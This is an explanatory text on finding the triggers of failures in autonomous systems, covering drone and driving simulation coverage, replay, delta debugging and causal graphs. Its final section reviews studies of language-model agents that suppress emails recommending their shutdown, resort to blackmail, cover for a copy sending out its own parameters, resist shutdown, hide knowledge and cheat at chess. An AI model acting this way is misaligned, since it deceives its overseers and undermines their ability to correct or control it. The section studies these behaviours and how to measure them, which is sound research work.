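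Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *WM-Cov* that autonomous-driving failures often arise from interactions between the driving context and the vehicle's behaviour. This is a good reason to test combinations, but it doesn't show how many conditions a typical failure needs. NIST's findings justify covering four-way to six-way combinations of a vehicle's software settings where the programs resemble those NIST studied. For a learned driving policy, such coverage is a reasonable start, but passing every test would be weak evidence that no dangerous combinations remain.

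### Measuring coverage in driving simulation

Much recent research searches for dangerous driving scenarios instead of working through a fixed design. Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, reviewed 110 studies, 87 of which identified or generated "corner cases", the high-risk situations most likely to expose a weakness. Studies that try to identify such cases usually combine a search program with a simulator. Because these searches concentrate runs near failures, their results don't give a balanced estimate of each factor's effect.

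Researchers also lack a common way to report how much of the range of possible conditions their tests have covered. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025), by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, found no standard measures for evaluating generated scenarios, and too little coverage of scenarios specific to the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to operate.

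WM-Cov is one proposed measure. Cui and colleagues designed it for simulators that use AI to generate the surroundings as the car drives. Such a simulator may not produce what testers ask for. They might request a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and get a daytime scene with only vehicles. WM-Cov therefore separates three kinds of coverage:

- Requested coverage counts the conditions that testers asked for.
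- Realised coverage counts the conditions that actually occurred.
- Valid coverage counts only conditions that occurred in plausible runs, leaving out duplicates and simulator errors.

Suppose the drone's team requests all 180 pair combinations from its ten factors. The logs show that only 170 occurred, partly because the drone avoided some conditions by changing its route. For eight of those, the only runs are ones in which the simulated drone flew through a solid pipe. The team has realised 94% of what it requested, but its valid coverage is 162 out of 180, or 90%. (These figures are invented.)

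Cui and colleagues made 360 requests to a driving simulator in their main experiment, using two driving planners and six sets of conditions. The simulator fully realised 304 requests and partly realised the other 56. On a separate set of routes, it fully realised 74 of 80 requests. Counting every request as a completed test would have overstated coverage in both cases.

WM-Cov combines coverage of single conditions with coverage of pairs. Its stopping rule allows a team to finish when new runs add little valid coverage and few new kinds of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, and every required condition has been covered. The team chooses the thresholds, so two teams with the same results could reasonably stop at different times. A condition also counts as covered after a single valid run, and at the drone's 30% failure rate, that run would show no failure 70% of the time.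 The team therefore has to report the number of runs and the failure rate for each important combination as well as the percentage covered.

### When changing one factor at a time is the better choice

Statisticians have long criticised one-factor-at-a-time testing for being inefficient and missing interactions, but some have defended it for particular uses. The statistician Cuthbert Daniel argued that it is economical when random error is small compared with the expected main effects. A team that can see a clear difference after one run under each condition doesn't need the extra precision of a factorial design. Daniel recognised that two-factor interactions can bias the results, and proposed adding a few runs to estimate them. After testing the drone under three conditions, the team would add missions with both low sun and degraded positioning.

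Other researchers have studied an adaptive version of one-at-a-time testing for improving a design. The engineer changes one setting, keeps the change if performance improves, and reverses it otherwise. She repeats this once for each remaining setting. With *k* two-level settings, this takes *k* + 1 tests.

In *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer compared an adaptive one-factor-at-a-time method with orthogonal arrays, balanced designs that include many fractional factorials. They simulated both using 66 measured outcomes from 27 published full factorial experiments. Under some conditions, the adaptive method produced larger improvements on average, although it was less statistically efficient and gave less information about why performance had improved.

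The adaptive method can do better because the engineer tests each new change alongside the changes she has already kept. If two settings work especially well together, she has a good chance of keeping both without measuring their interaction. This advantage depends on fairly large interactions and fairly small random error. If random error is large, she may keep a harmful change or reject a useful one by chance. If interactions are weak, a fractional design gives more precise estimates with little aliasing.

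The engineer can also combine the two approaches. Frey's lecture slides, *Robust Design*, describe changing one design setting at a time and testing each change under a small fractional design of conditions that users can't control. The engineer keeps the change if it makes performance vary less across those conditions. For example, the drone's team could adjust the camera's exposure and compare the old and new settings across the same four combinations of sun, wind and satellite quality.

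A team looking for failures could reverse the adaptive rule and keep each change that makes performance worse. With the drone, the team would start at a failure rate of 1% and keep low sun because it raises the rate to 2%. Degrading the satellite positioning as well would then raise the rate to 30%. The team would find the dangerous combination after testing three conditions, whereas returning to baseline after each change would miss it. But with 100 runs per condition, low sun would produce more failures than the baseline only about 61% of the time. Otherwise, the team would drop low sun and miss the combination. As in a boundary search, measuring the drone's distance from obstacles would probably work better than counting failures.

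One-factor-at-a-time testing is also easier to do safely. The team can stop after any change and examine the result, which matters when each real flight is expensive and a surprise could destroy the drone. It takes on one new danger at a time and doesn't have to complete a balanced set of flights before learning anything. But the team still has to fly the drone under combined conditions before allowing it to meet them together in normal use, starting with any pair that disables both a component and its backup.

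## Finding what triggered a failure

The drone's team can start a simulated mission in fog, but the drone chooses its own speed. Because that speed depends partly on the fog, comparing fast and slow runs can mislead in ways that comparing foggy and clear runs does not.

### When the system reacts to the condition

Suppose the drone usually slows down in fog. The table gives invented figures.

| | Collision rate when flying fast | Collision rate when flying slowly | Share of runs flown slowly |
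|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Fog | 10% | 2% | 90% |

The overall collision rates depend on how often the drone chooses each speed:

Clear: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 1.85%

Fog: 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

Fog therefore raises the overall collision rate by about half, but it multiplies the rate by five when the drone flies fast and by four when it flies slowly. The overall increase is fog's total effect, which includes the drone's reaction to fog. The team can use it to estimate how many more collisions to expect on foggy days if the drone keeps behaving as it does now. The increase at a fixed speed is fog's direct effect, which the team needs if it plans to change how the drone chooses its speed. If a new planner flew slowly in only 10% of foggy runs, the same share as in clear air, the collision rate in fog would be 9.2%.

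The fixed-speed comparison is reliable if the team set the speed, for instance in a factorial design with fog and speed as factors, but it can mislead if the drone chose the speed. For example, the drone might fly slowly in clear air only when it has lost its landmarks, which is itself dangerous. All the slow, clear runs would then have a problem that many of the slow, foggy runs lack, and fog would look less harmful than it is.

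### Narrowing down a single failure

Researchers have built many tools that find driving failures, but Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) noted in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* that there had been little work on finding the causes. A team can do much of this work in six steps, each of which holds more of the run fixed or changes one part of it. In the example below, also invented, the drone hits a pipe during a simulated mission in fog and strong wind.

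1. **Repeat the run.** The team runs the same mission 100 times without deliberately changing anything, and the drone collides in 30 of them. This separates a dependable failure from a partly random one, and gives the team a rate to compare with later results.
2. **Replay the recorded inputs.** The team feeds the planner the inputs it received in the failed run. The planner again plots a path through a narrow passage between two tanks. This isolates the planner, and shows that those inputs are enough to produce that path. If the path had been different, the team would look for something missing from the recording, such as the planner's memory or the timing of its inputs.
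3. **Restart from a saved state.** From a state saved 60 seconds before the collision, the drone still collides in about 30 of 100 runs. From 20 seconds before, it collides in 88. This isolates the period that mostly decided the outcome. The saved state has to include the software's memory as well as the drone's position and speed.
4. **Force one decision.** During those 40 seconds, the drone chose the passage over an open route around the tanks. The team restarts from the earlier state, overrides that choice and leaves the drone free afterwards. It collides in 88 of 100 runs through the passage and one of 100 on the open route. This isolates the effect of the choice from the conditions that led to it.
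5. **Swap one component.** The team keeps forcing the drone through the passage, but replaces its position estimate with the true position, which the simulator knows. Collisions fall from 88 to three, so most of them depend on errors in the estimate. The position software may still be working as designed, with inputs too poor for anyone to calculate a good position.
6. **Remove conditions until the failure disappears.** The team restores the original software and removes one condition at a time, still forcing the drone through the passage. Collisions almost stop without the fog, and also without the steel that blocks satellite signals. Removing the wind makes little difference.

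The team would have reached a different answer if it had removed conditions while the drone was free to choose its route. In calm air, the open route takes much less energy, so the drone always chooses it and almost never collides. Wind therefore helps trigger collisions in the full mission because it leads the drone to choose the passage, but it has little to do with why the passage is dangerous. If the team only taught the planner to avoid the passage in wind, the positioning problem would remain and could cause collisions when something else led the drone there.

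Forcing a decision can also create a situation that the system would never reach by itself. If the drone always refuses gaps narrower than 2 metres, the team learns little about its normal missions by forcing it through one. The team also can't restore the exact wind and light of a real flight, so it has to recreate the moment in simulation for steps 3 and 4 and check that the simulated drone fails in the same way.

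### When a replay stops being valid

A replay is an open-loop test, so it is valid only while the system acts much as it did in the recording. Suppose the team repairs the planner and replays the failed run. At 340 seconds, the new planner turns towards the open route, but the recorded positions continue into the passage, where the drone would no longer be. The planner's output after that moment therefore does not show how the new version would finish the mission. The team can use the replay to confirm that the decision changed, but has to continue from that moment in a closed-loop simulation to test the rest of the mission.

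Within this limit, replay can reproduce failures that full reruns miss. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied collisions of the Baidu Apollo driving system. In one scenario, a car stood in Apollo's way and another was waiting at a red light. Apollo stopped behind the waiting car in 16 of 20 simulations. In the other four, it turned left from a lane meant for going straight and hit the waiting car.

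Apollo's planner gives the same output for the same input, but its input depends on timing. Apollo's modules run separately and send each other messages, and the planner uses the latest message it has received from each, so a small delay changes which position it combines with which prediction. DeFT records the messages without altering Apollo's software and works out which ones the planner probably used for each plan. It then feeds them to the planner again in order, which also restores the planner's internal state.

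Eight test generators produced 6,158 scenarios, 658 of which ended in a collision. Huai and colleagues reran each scenario nine more times. Each round of reruns reproduced 86% to 91% of the collisions, and only 72% of the collisions occurred in every round. DeFT reproduced the faulty plan for all 658 collisions every time. It also reproduced 224,888 individual plans exactly, while a full rerun reproduced about 1,100 on average.

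DeFT can reproduce a faulty plan but not a crash, because it leaves out the software that carries out the plan and the other vehicles' reactions. Its test for a repair is also fairly weak, because a repaired planner passes if it no longer produces a plan close to the faulty one, even if the new plan is dangerous in another way.

Recordings can also help a team find the events that led to an accident. *ACAV* (2024) describes a program that finds these events automatically. On 1,206 accident recordings from versions of Apollo with planted faults, the program correctly identified the causal events in 96% of the accidents due to prediction errors and 86% of those due to planning errors. Real accidents may be harder to trace because several parts can contribute to one accident, as in the Tempe crash.

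### Why identical runs end differently

A test is flaky if its result changes when neither the software nor the test has changed. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, were potentially flaky.

The variation can come from the policy, the simulator or the timing. A policy may choose actions partly at random, and a simulator may generate random gusts or sensor noise. Timing varies because a busy computer finishes the same tasks at slightly different times, or in a different order.

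A team can control much of the first two with a fixed seed, the number from which a program generates its random values. The same seed gives the same sequence of values, but a software change can alter how the program uses them. If the repaired planner draws one extra random number, every later gust and sensor error changes too. The team can prevent this by giving each component its own generator.

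Fixed seeds don't control timing, and some simulators don't follow them fully. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) reports that CARLA's pedestrians move differently even with the same seed. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) also reports significant differences between CARLA runs with the same starting conditions and sequence of events. Removing these differences would require controlling the order in which the computer runs its tasks as well as the random numbers.

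Even a repeatable run is only one sample of the noise the system will encounter. To compare two planners, the drone's team can run both with the same 50 seeds, which makes it less likely that one planner gets easier gusts.

A single rerun is weak evidence about a cause. In the earlier example, the drone fails in 30% of missions with both low sun and degraded satellite positioning. Suppose the team removes dust from such a mission, runs it once and sees no collision. That would happen 70% of the time even if dust had nothing to do with the failure. A collision would be more informative, because it would show that the drone can fail without dust. Dust might still make failure more likely, though. If removing dust reduced the failure rate from 30% to 10%, the team would need about 62 runs with dust and 62 without for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference.

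*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests running each test in two simulators and trusting the results more when they agree. This can filter out failures caused by one simulator's quirks. It won't reveal an error that both share, such as a simulated laser that always detects thin pipes.

### Delta debugging

When a failing run contains many conditions or events, a program can remove them automatically. Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt's method for this, delta debugging, repeatedly cuts a failing input down to a smaller one that still fails. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* sets out the algorithm:

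1. Split the input into two parts and test each alone. If one fails, keep only that part and start again.
2. If neither fails, test what remains after leaving out each part in turn. If a remainder fails, keep it and continue. (With only two parts, this repeats the first step.)
3. If no remainder fails either, split the input into smaller parts and repeat both steps.
4. Stop when the parts are single items and the failure disappears whichever one the program leaves out.

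Suppose a drone mission has eight adverse conditions, in this order: wind, dust, low sun, moved equipment, cold battery, degraded positioning, moving workers and a heavier camera. For the moment, assume that the drone fails whenever low sun and degraded positioning occur together, and never otherwise. It passes with either half of the list, because each half contains only one of the two, and so it also passes with each of the four successive pairs. The program then leaves out one pair at a time. The drone still fails without wind and dust, so the program drops both. It next drops the workers and camera, then the moved equipment, then the cold battery. Low sun and degraded positioning remain, and removing either makes the drone pass.

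This takes 16 different tests, whereas removing the eight conditions one at a time would take only eight. Delta debugging saves time when an input has hundreds or thousands of items and few of them matter, because it can then discard large blocks at once. The result isn't necessarily the smallest possible trigger, or the only one. If dust and a cold battery together could also make the drone fail, the program might find that pair and never report the other.

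*A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a similar technique for traffic, which removes other vehicles from a failing scenario one at a time and permanently leaves out any that aren't needed to reproduce the failure. Some of the remaining vehicles may have only influenced the car's route, like the wind in the drone's mission.

The method is unreliable if the failure is partly random and the program runs each test only once. At the drone's real failure rate of 30%, removing one condition at a time would wrongly keep about four of the six irrelevant conditions on average, and the chance of discarding all six would be less than 0.1%. Running each test nine times and counting any collision as a failure would detect the failure 96% of the time. But the drone still collides in 2% of missions with only one of the two important conditions, so nine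 runs would include a collision about 17% of the time, and the program would wrongly discard the other important condition. If the program instead ran each test 30 times and required at least four collisions, the chance of either mistake would be less than 1% per removal.

Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) also use 30 runs by default in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*. They tested two systems. The first was a program that assigns lifts to passengers and makes some of its choices at random. Its test inputs were full days of traffic with 3,105 to 6,558 passengers. The second was a small wheeled robot, steered by a neural network, that left its track on simulated versions of three racing circuits. Its randomness came mainly from the simulator, image processing and message delays.

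Their program first groups the failures, because the same input can cause different ones, and selects the most common group. It then accepts a shorter input only if it reproduces that failure with similar characteristics, and does so about as often as the original input or more often. For the robot, a shorter input means starting farther along the track, at the position and heading it had reached there.

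Running every candidate 30 times is slow, so a second version tries each shorter input once. It makes the full comparison if the failure doesn't appear, or when it has a final candidate, and goes back to a longer input if necessary. Its median running time was lower in all nine scenarios, but the difference was statistically significant in only three.

The shortened inputs reproduced the failure more often than the original ones. With the faster version, the median reproduction rate was 100% on two of the robot's circuits and above 80% on the third. Valle and colleagues attribute this to the shorter runs, which give random differences less time to build up. This is plausible, but the acceptance rule probably contributes too, because it rejects shorter inputs that reproduce the failure much less often.

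They also tried starting from moments when the surroundings were stable, such as when every lift was standing still. This significantly shortened the input for only one of the six days of lift traffic and for none of the robot's circuits. A drone in flight is more like the robot, since it rarely comes to rest in the same state from one run to the next.

### Causal graphs and adjustment

Forcing decisions and removing conditions require new runs. If the team has only the logs of past runs and wants to know whether flying slowly prevents collisions, a causal graph can help it choose which runs to compare. The graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each possible cause to each variable it might affect. For the foggy missions, arrows lead from fog to both speed and collisions, and from speed to collisions.

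Suppose the logs contain 10,000 clear runs and 10,000 foggy ones, with the rates given earlier. The drone flew slowly in 10,000 of them and had 185 collisions, or 1.85%. It flew fast in the other 10,000 and had 280, or 2.8%. The slow runs had a collision rate about a third lower, but this understates the benefit of flying slowly because most of them took place in fog, which is dangerous at any speed. Fog is a confounder, a variable that affects both the supposed cause (speed) and the outcome (collisions).

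To remove its influence, the team calculates the collision rate for each speed separately in clear air and in fog, and then averages the two rates according to how common each kind of weather is:

Slow: ½ × 0.5% + ½ × 2% = 1.25%

Fast: ½ × 2% + ½ × 10% = 6%

Slow flight therefore prevents almost four fifths of collisions. These are the rates the team would expect if it forced the drone to fly at one speed in all weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes such an intervention as do(speed = slow), to distinguish it from merely observing that the drone flew slowly. In general, for a cause X, an outcome Y and a confounder Z:

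P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over every value z

The arrows in the graph determine which variables to adjust for. A team that wants the total effect of fog should not adjust for speed, because slowing the drone is part of that effect. Leaving out an arrow is also a strong claim that one variable has no direct effect on another. If lost landmarks both slow the drone and endanger it, but the graph leaves them out, the formula gives a precise but wrong answer.

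### A case study with hidden and interacting variables

Foster and colleagues applied this approach to CARLA and to two driving systems, TCP and CARLA Garage. Each system has a trained agent, which drives using its sensors, and a "privileged" one, which receives the road layout and the positions of other road users directly. Each scenario took an average of about 13 minutes to run, which was a good reason to use the same data for several tests. The researchers drew one causal graph and used it to check three requirements.

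The first was that CARLA's public ranking of driving systems applies the right penalty for each offence. The score should follow this formula:

score = penalty × share of route completed × (1 − share of route outside the lane)

For example, the penalty is 1 for no offence and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. Leaving the lane loses more points on a longer completed route, so the last two terms interact. When the researchers included this interaction, every penalty they could estimate matched the rules. When they left it out, two tests of CARLA Garage's trained agent failed even though the scoring was correct. In one example, the estimated penalty for hitting a vehicle was 0.48 instead of 0.6. Ignoring an interaction can therefore produce a false alarm. But the researchers took the form of the interaction from the published formula, so the result doesn't show that they would have found an unknown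 one.

The second requirement was that a driving system should do equally well in a different car. Both trained agents did worse in a small BMW than in the Lincoln they had trained in, and their average penalty value dropped by about 0.11. The researchers repeated the analysis with half the data, chosen so that the two cars never drove the same route, and got similar estimates. TCP's privileged agent did slightly better in the BMW, which was odd because it wasn't a trained model. The test itself caused this difference, because some scenarios began with the car already committing an offence, such as standing just in front of a red light, and this happened less often with the shorter BMW.

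The third requirement was that a newer version of CARLA should not take longer to simulate each second of driving. More traffic can both slow the computer and lengthen the journey, but the logs didn't record the number of vehicles and pedestrians. To account for these hidden variables, the researchers used route length as an instrument. An instrument is a recorded variable that affects the supposed cause, affects the outcome only through that cause, and is independent of the hidden variables. If an extra 100 metres adds 10 seconds of simulated time and 45 seconds of computing time, each simulated second takes 4.5 seconds to compute. On this measure, the newer version was slower for all four agents. For TCP's trained agent, each simulated second took 6.8 seconds to compute, up from 4.5 in the older version.

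To check the method, the researchers changed TCP's code to record the traffic, worked out the numbers for CARLA Garage from its code, and adjusted for the traffic directly. The instrument's estimates differed from the directly adjusted ones by a median of 0.31 seconds, while unadjusted estimates differed by only 0.001 seconds. The hidden traffic had hardly distorted the comparison, so the case study provides little evidence about how well the instrument works when a hidden variable has a large effect.

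The two methods also gave different results for CARLA Garage's privileged agent. The instrument indicated that the new version was slower. With direct adjustment, the test passed because the 95% confidence intervals for the two versions overlapped slightly. Passing a test whenever the intervals overlap is too lenient, because they can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is statistically significant, as it appears to be here.

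Foster and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the requirements and drew the graph themselves, which may have favoured their method. The study shows that a team can reuse ordinary test data to answer several causal questions. It remains unknown how often engineers would draw a correct graph of a less familiar system.

### Using a causal graph to choose new tests

A program can also learn the graph from data. *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues, 2024) describes a program called CART that does this. CART starts with the results of earlier tests and looks for a graph that fits the statistical relationships between their inputs and outcomes. It then takes a promising test, changes one input, such as the road type or the car's target speed, and uses the graph to predict how close the car would come to breaking each safety requirement.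 CART runs only the tests it predicts will be most dangerous in the simulator, adds their results to its data and learns a new graph.

About half the time, CART changes the input that has arrows to the most safety outcomes in its graph. Otherwise it changes a random input, so that an early mistake in the graph doesn't confine the search to a few inputs. Giamattei and colleagues tested CART on the driving system Pylot in the CARLA simulator. They report that it exposed more safety violations than recent search methods, and did so more efficiently.

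Adjustment is useful in such a search because the inputs don't stay independent. If the program keeps tests that combine sharp bends with high speed, speed will appear more dangerous than it is on a straight road. If the program instead chose every input independently at random, a simple comparison would measure each input's total effect without adjustment.

A partly wrong graph can still point towards dangerous tests, so finding more violations doesn't establish that the learned graph is correct. Several graphs can also fit the same data equally well, and the learning methods generally assume that the data include every common cause of the variables. Foster and colleagues point out that a learned graph describes how the system actually behaves, including its faults, so testers can't use it to determine which effects ought to be there. If the planner speeds the drone up in fog because of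 a programming error, the learned graph will contain an arrow from fog to speed, and an engineer still has to recognise that the drone should have slowed down.

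## Isolating the triggers of unsanctioned behaviour in language-model agents

A language-model agent can fail at its task, as the drone does when it hits a pipe, but it can also act competently in a way that the people responsible for it would forbid. Testers call this unsanctioned behaviour. For example, an agent that sorts a manager's messages might hide one that recommends switching the agent off. To find out what triggers such behaviour, testers place the agent in a made-up situation, change parts of it and compare how often the behaviour occurs.

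### When the conditions are made of text

The test environment for a language-model agent consists of text and tools. The text includes the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, and the emails and files it reads during its task. The tools let it take actions, such as forwarding or deleting an email.

Suppose the industrial site also has a language-model agent that sorts the site manager's email. (This agent and its figures are invented too.) One email complains that the agent loses important messages, and the testers want to know what makes the agent delete it. They could vary these factors:

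| Factor | One level | Another level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The system prompt tells the agent to keep the site running at all times | No stated goal |
| Threat | An email announces that another program will replace the agent on Friday | No such email |
| Oversight | The manager checks every deleted email | No mention of checks |
| Instruction | Ask the manager when in doubt | Solve problems independently |
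| Irrelevant content | 40 unrelated emails | Five unrelated emails |

Testers can give the agent exactly the same words a thousand times, but they can't control what the model infers from them. The agent learns from the email about Friday that it faces replacement. It may also infer that the manager is dissatisfied, that time is short, or that the situation is a test. If deletions rise from 2% to 6%, any of these could be the reason.

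An experiment at AISI shows how hard it is to change only one variable. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) wanted to vary whether an unsanctioned action would succeed separately from whether people would review the agent's actions. In one version, they made success less likely by telling the agent that someone would manually review its external emails before they were sent. In another, they mentioned a person independently checking the same material. Both changes make the action less likely to succeed, but also more likely to be noticed.

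Testers can narrow down the cause by writing several texts that share only the intended meaning. They can also remove the part they are testing and keep most of the remaining text. For example, if an email says that the agent will be replaced on Friday, they can change it to say that a different program will be replaced. This keeps the drama and the deadline but removes the threat to the agent. Järviniemi and colleagues included threats to other programs, but grouped them at the same level as milder threats to the agent itself, such as a restriction of its abilities, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the danger to the agent.

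### Why a misbehaviour rate needs a comparison

Many earlier studies reported how often an agent misbehaved in one striking scenario. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), also from AISI, criticises this research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The paper compares the research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but did not check how often such combinations would occur by chance. One of them later reviewed his recordings and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

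One of their objections is that researchers and journalists make too much of anecdotes. In a famous example, OpenAI's GPT-4 deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, into solving a test meant to keep out machines. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to missing or weak control conditions. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. In the control condition, they told it to answer correctly. The comparison shows that the model can hide its knowledge, but it also fits the explanation that models follow instructions. In another study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating, but the study's definition of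 a hack also included unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones.

Summerfield and colleagues' most useful suggestion for testers concerns the cover story. Suppose researchers tell a model to complete a set of problems at all costs and also to shut down halfway through. If it sometimes carries on, they may report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way. The dessert version would make a good control. If the model ignored the second instruction equally often in both versions, the conflict between instructions would be enough to explain the result. If it did so much more often in the shutdown version, something about shutdown would be affecting its behaviour.

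Summerfield and colleagues raise similar doubts about Anthropic's 2025 research on agentic misalignment, in which an agent discovered from emails that an employee was having an affair and used this to blackmail him. The scenario put the agent under strong pressure and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. They conclude that the result is weak evidence of how often agents would resort to blackmail in less contrived circumstances. They also object to describing models as "pretending" or "willing" to cause harm, because a model can play many roles and has no single identity.

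In reply, a researcher who worked on several of the criticised studies accepts that controls are essential for any claim about how likely a behaviour is, since it is easy to instruct a model to do almost anything. But the researcher argues that the blackmail scenario was a stress test, and was openly presented as one. A stress test is meant to disprove the claim that a model always follows its rules, and one clear violation is enough for that. The researcher also defends the language of beliefs and desires, arguing that users mostly meet one role, the default assistant, and that it makes sense to describe what that role believes and wants.

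The two sides are partly answering different questions. A single case of blackmail proves that the model's training has not ruled blackmail out, but to find out which part of the scenario caused it, the tester needs to change the parts. Anthropic's study did some of this with ablations, versions of a scenario with one element removed, to examine the threat of replacement and the conflict between the agent's goal and the company's. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, both made harmful behaviour more common. But even a careful ablation can mislead if the researchers have already adjusted the scenario to produce the behaviour.

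### Circular analysis

Järviniemi and colleagues usually saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their tests. They had to rewrite the scenarios until the behaviour appeared, and they note that Anthropic's researchers had made similar adjustments. This creates a problem called circular analysis, in which researchers choose a scenario because it gives a certain result and then treat that result as evidence about its causes.

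Suppose the testers of the invented email agent write 20 versions of their story. With the threat of replacement, the agent deletes the complaint 20% of the time in two versions and 1% of the time in the other 18. Without the threat, two different versions have the 20% rate and the rest have the 1% rate. The average deletion rate is 2.9% either way, so the threat has no effect on average.

The testers try their versions with the threat until they find one with a 20% deletion rate. They then remove the threat, the rate falls to 1%, and they conclude that the threat makes deletion 20 times as common. If they had searched without the threat, they would have found a different version, and the rate would have fallen from 20% to 1% when they *added* the threat.

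This error comes from choosing a version by its result under one condition and then comparing that result with its result under a condition that was not used to choose it. Any element present during the search will tend to look important, including the date or the manager's name. More runs would not correct the error, because the rates are real for each version.

The testers can reduce the problem by testing each version on a random mixture of the two conditions. If the threat is present half the time, all four unusual versions have an average rate of 10.5%, so the search doesn't favour those that depend on the threat. Järviniemi and colleagues used this approach, judging each rewrite by its results across randomly chosen combinations of conditions and randomly chosen models.

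Their mixture was uneven, however. They included a goal conflict in 75% of runs, some kind of threat in 75% and oversight in only 25%, because they expected this to produce more unsanctioned behaviour. In the email example, if the threat is present 75% of the time, the versions that depend on it average 15.25% and their opposites only 5.75%, so the search again favours the threat. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge this bias but think it is too small to be a major limitation. They also acknowledge that fair comparisons within a scenario don't make it realistic. They tuned every environment to produce unsanctioned behaviour, so it is unclear how far the results apply to ordinary use.

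### Twelve factors in eleven environments

Järviniemi and colleagues built 11 environments from six basic scenarios, one of them adapted from Anthropic's study. In one group, an assistant chooses which workplace messages a chief executive should see, and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In others, an agent can mark a security alert about an AI system as spam, fail to report that a copy of itself has tried to send its own parameters to an outside computer, or leave an email unsent when its user wants to oppose a purchase of computer chips.

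They varied 12 factors, six of which they called strategic:

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent has a stated goal | Instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour |
| Whether people's goals conflict with the agent's | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
| Whether the agent or another AI faces a threat | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant content |
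| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Date of the scenario |
| Whether people can read its reasoning | Name of the tag around its reasoning |

A strategic factor is one that changes how useful an unsanctioned action would be to an agent pursuing a goal. The distinction comes from the theory of instrumental convergence, according to which agents with very different final goals would find some of the same steps useful, such as avoiding being switched off. If agents behave as this theory predicts, strategic factors should strongly affect what they do. Järviniemi and colleagues describe their division of factors as a judgement call.

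The factors have between two and eight levels each, which makes about 7.4 million combinations. For each run, a program chose the level of each factor at random and independently of the others. As in a factorial design, every run therefore provided information about every factor in its environment. (A few factors did not fit some environments. The chip-purchase scenario had all 12, for example, but the spam filter had no goal conflict or threat.)

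The researchers collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. Another language model compared each run with a written description of the unsanctioned behaviour in that environment, and the researchers refined these descriptions until mistakes were rare. This model identified the behaviour in 132,669 runs, or 21%. The rate by model ranged from 4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 48% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and many pairs of model and environment had a rate of zero. Since the researchers had searched for the behaviour, these rates don't indicate how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. Some of the behaviour was also not deliberate. In the environment with the highest rate, 51%, the agent was supposed to report cheating by copies of itself, and many models did not read all the files.

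### Turning the results into odds ratios

The researchers analysed the runs with a logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes that either happen or don't. It gives the probability *P* of unsanctioned behaviour as:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂)))

The number *b* sets the starting rate for a particular model in a particular environment. Each *c* is the contribution of one factor at the level it had in that run, and it is positive if that level makes the behaviour more likely. The same equation is easier to read in terms of odds:

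odds = e^*b* × e^*c*₁ × e^*c*₂ × … × e^*c*₁₂

Each factor therefore multiplies the odds. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of runs, and adding a goal conflict doubles the odds. The odds start at 5/95, or about 0.053, and rise to about 0.105. To convert back to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds:

0.105 / 1.105 ≈ 9.5%

The same doubling would raise a rate of 50% to about 67%, and a rate of 96% to about 98%. If a second factor also doubled the odds, the two together would raise a rate of 5% to about 17.4%.

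Järviniemi and colleagues prefer this scale because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much greater relative change than one from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points. It also lets them combine models that misbehave at very different rates. Each pair of model and environment keeps its own *b*, but all pairs share the same factor effects. These shared effects are a kind of average, so they can hide opposite effects in different models.

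### What changed the agents' behaviour

Four factors had the largest effects. Giving the agent a goal and creating a conflict with people's goals generally made unsanctioned behaviour more common. Instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour reduced it, and instructions about independence also made a large difference. Goals and goal conflicts were the most consistent strategic factors. When they had a clear effect in a particular model and environment, they increased unsanctioned behaviour about 92% of the time. Threats and the privacy of the agent's reasoning had less consistent effects, and the effects of oversight were less consistent still.

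To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much each group improved the model's predictions, compared with a model that used no factors. If the improvement is *A* with only the strategic factors, *B* with only the non-strategic ones and *C* with all 12, the strategic share is:

(*A* − *B* + *C*) / 2*C*

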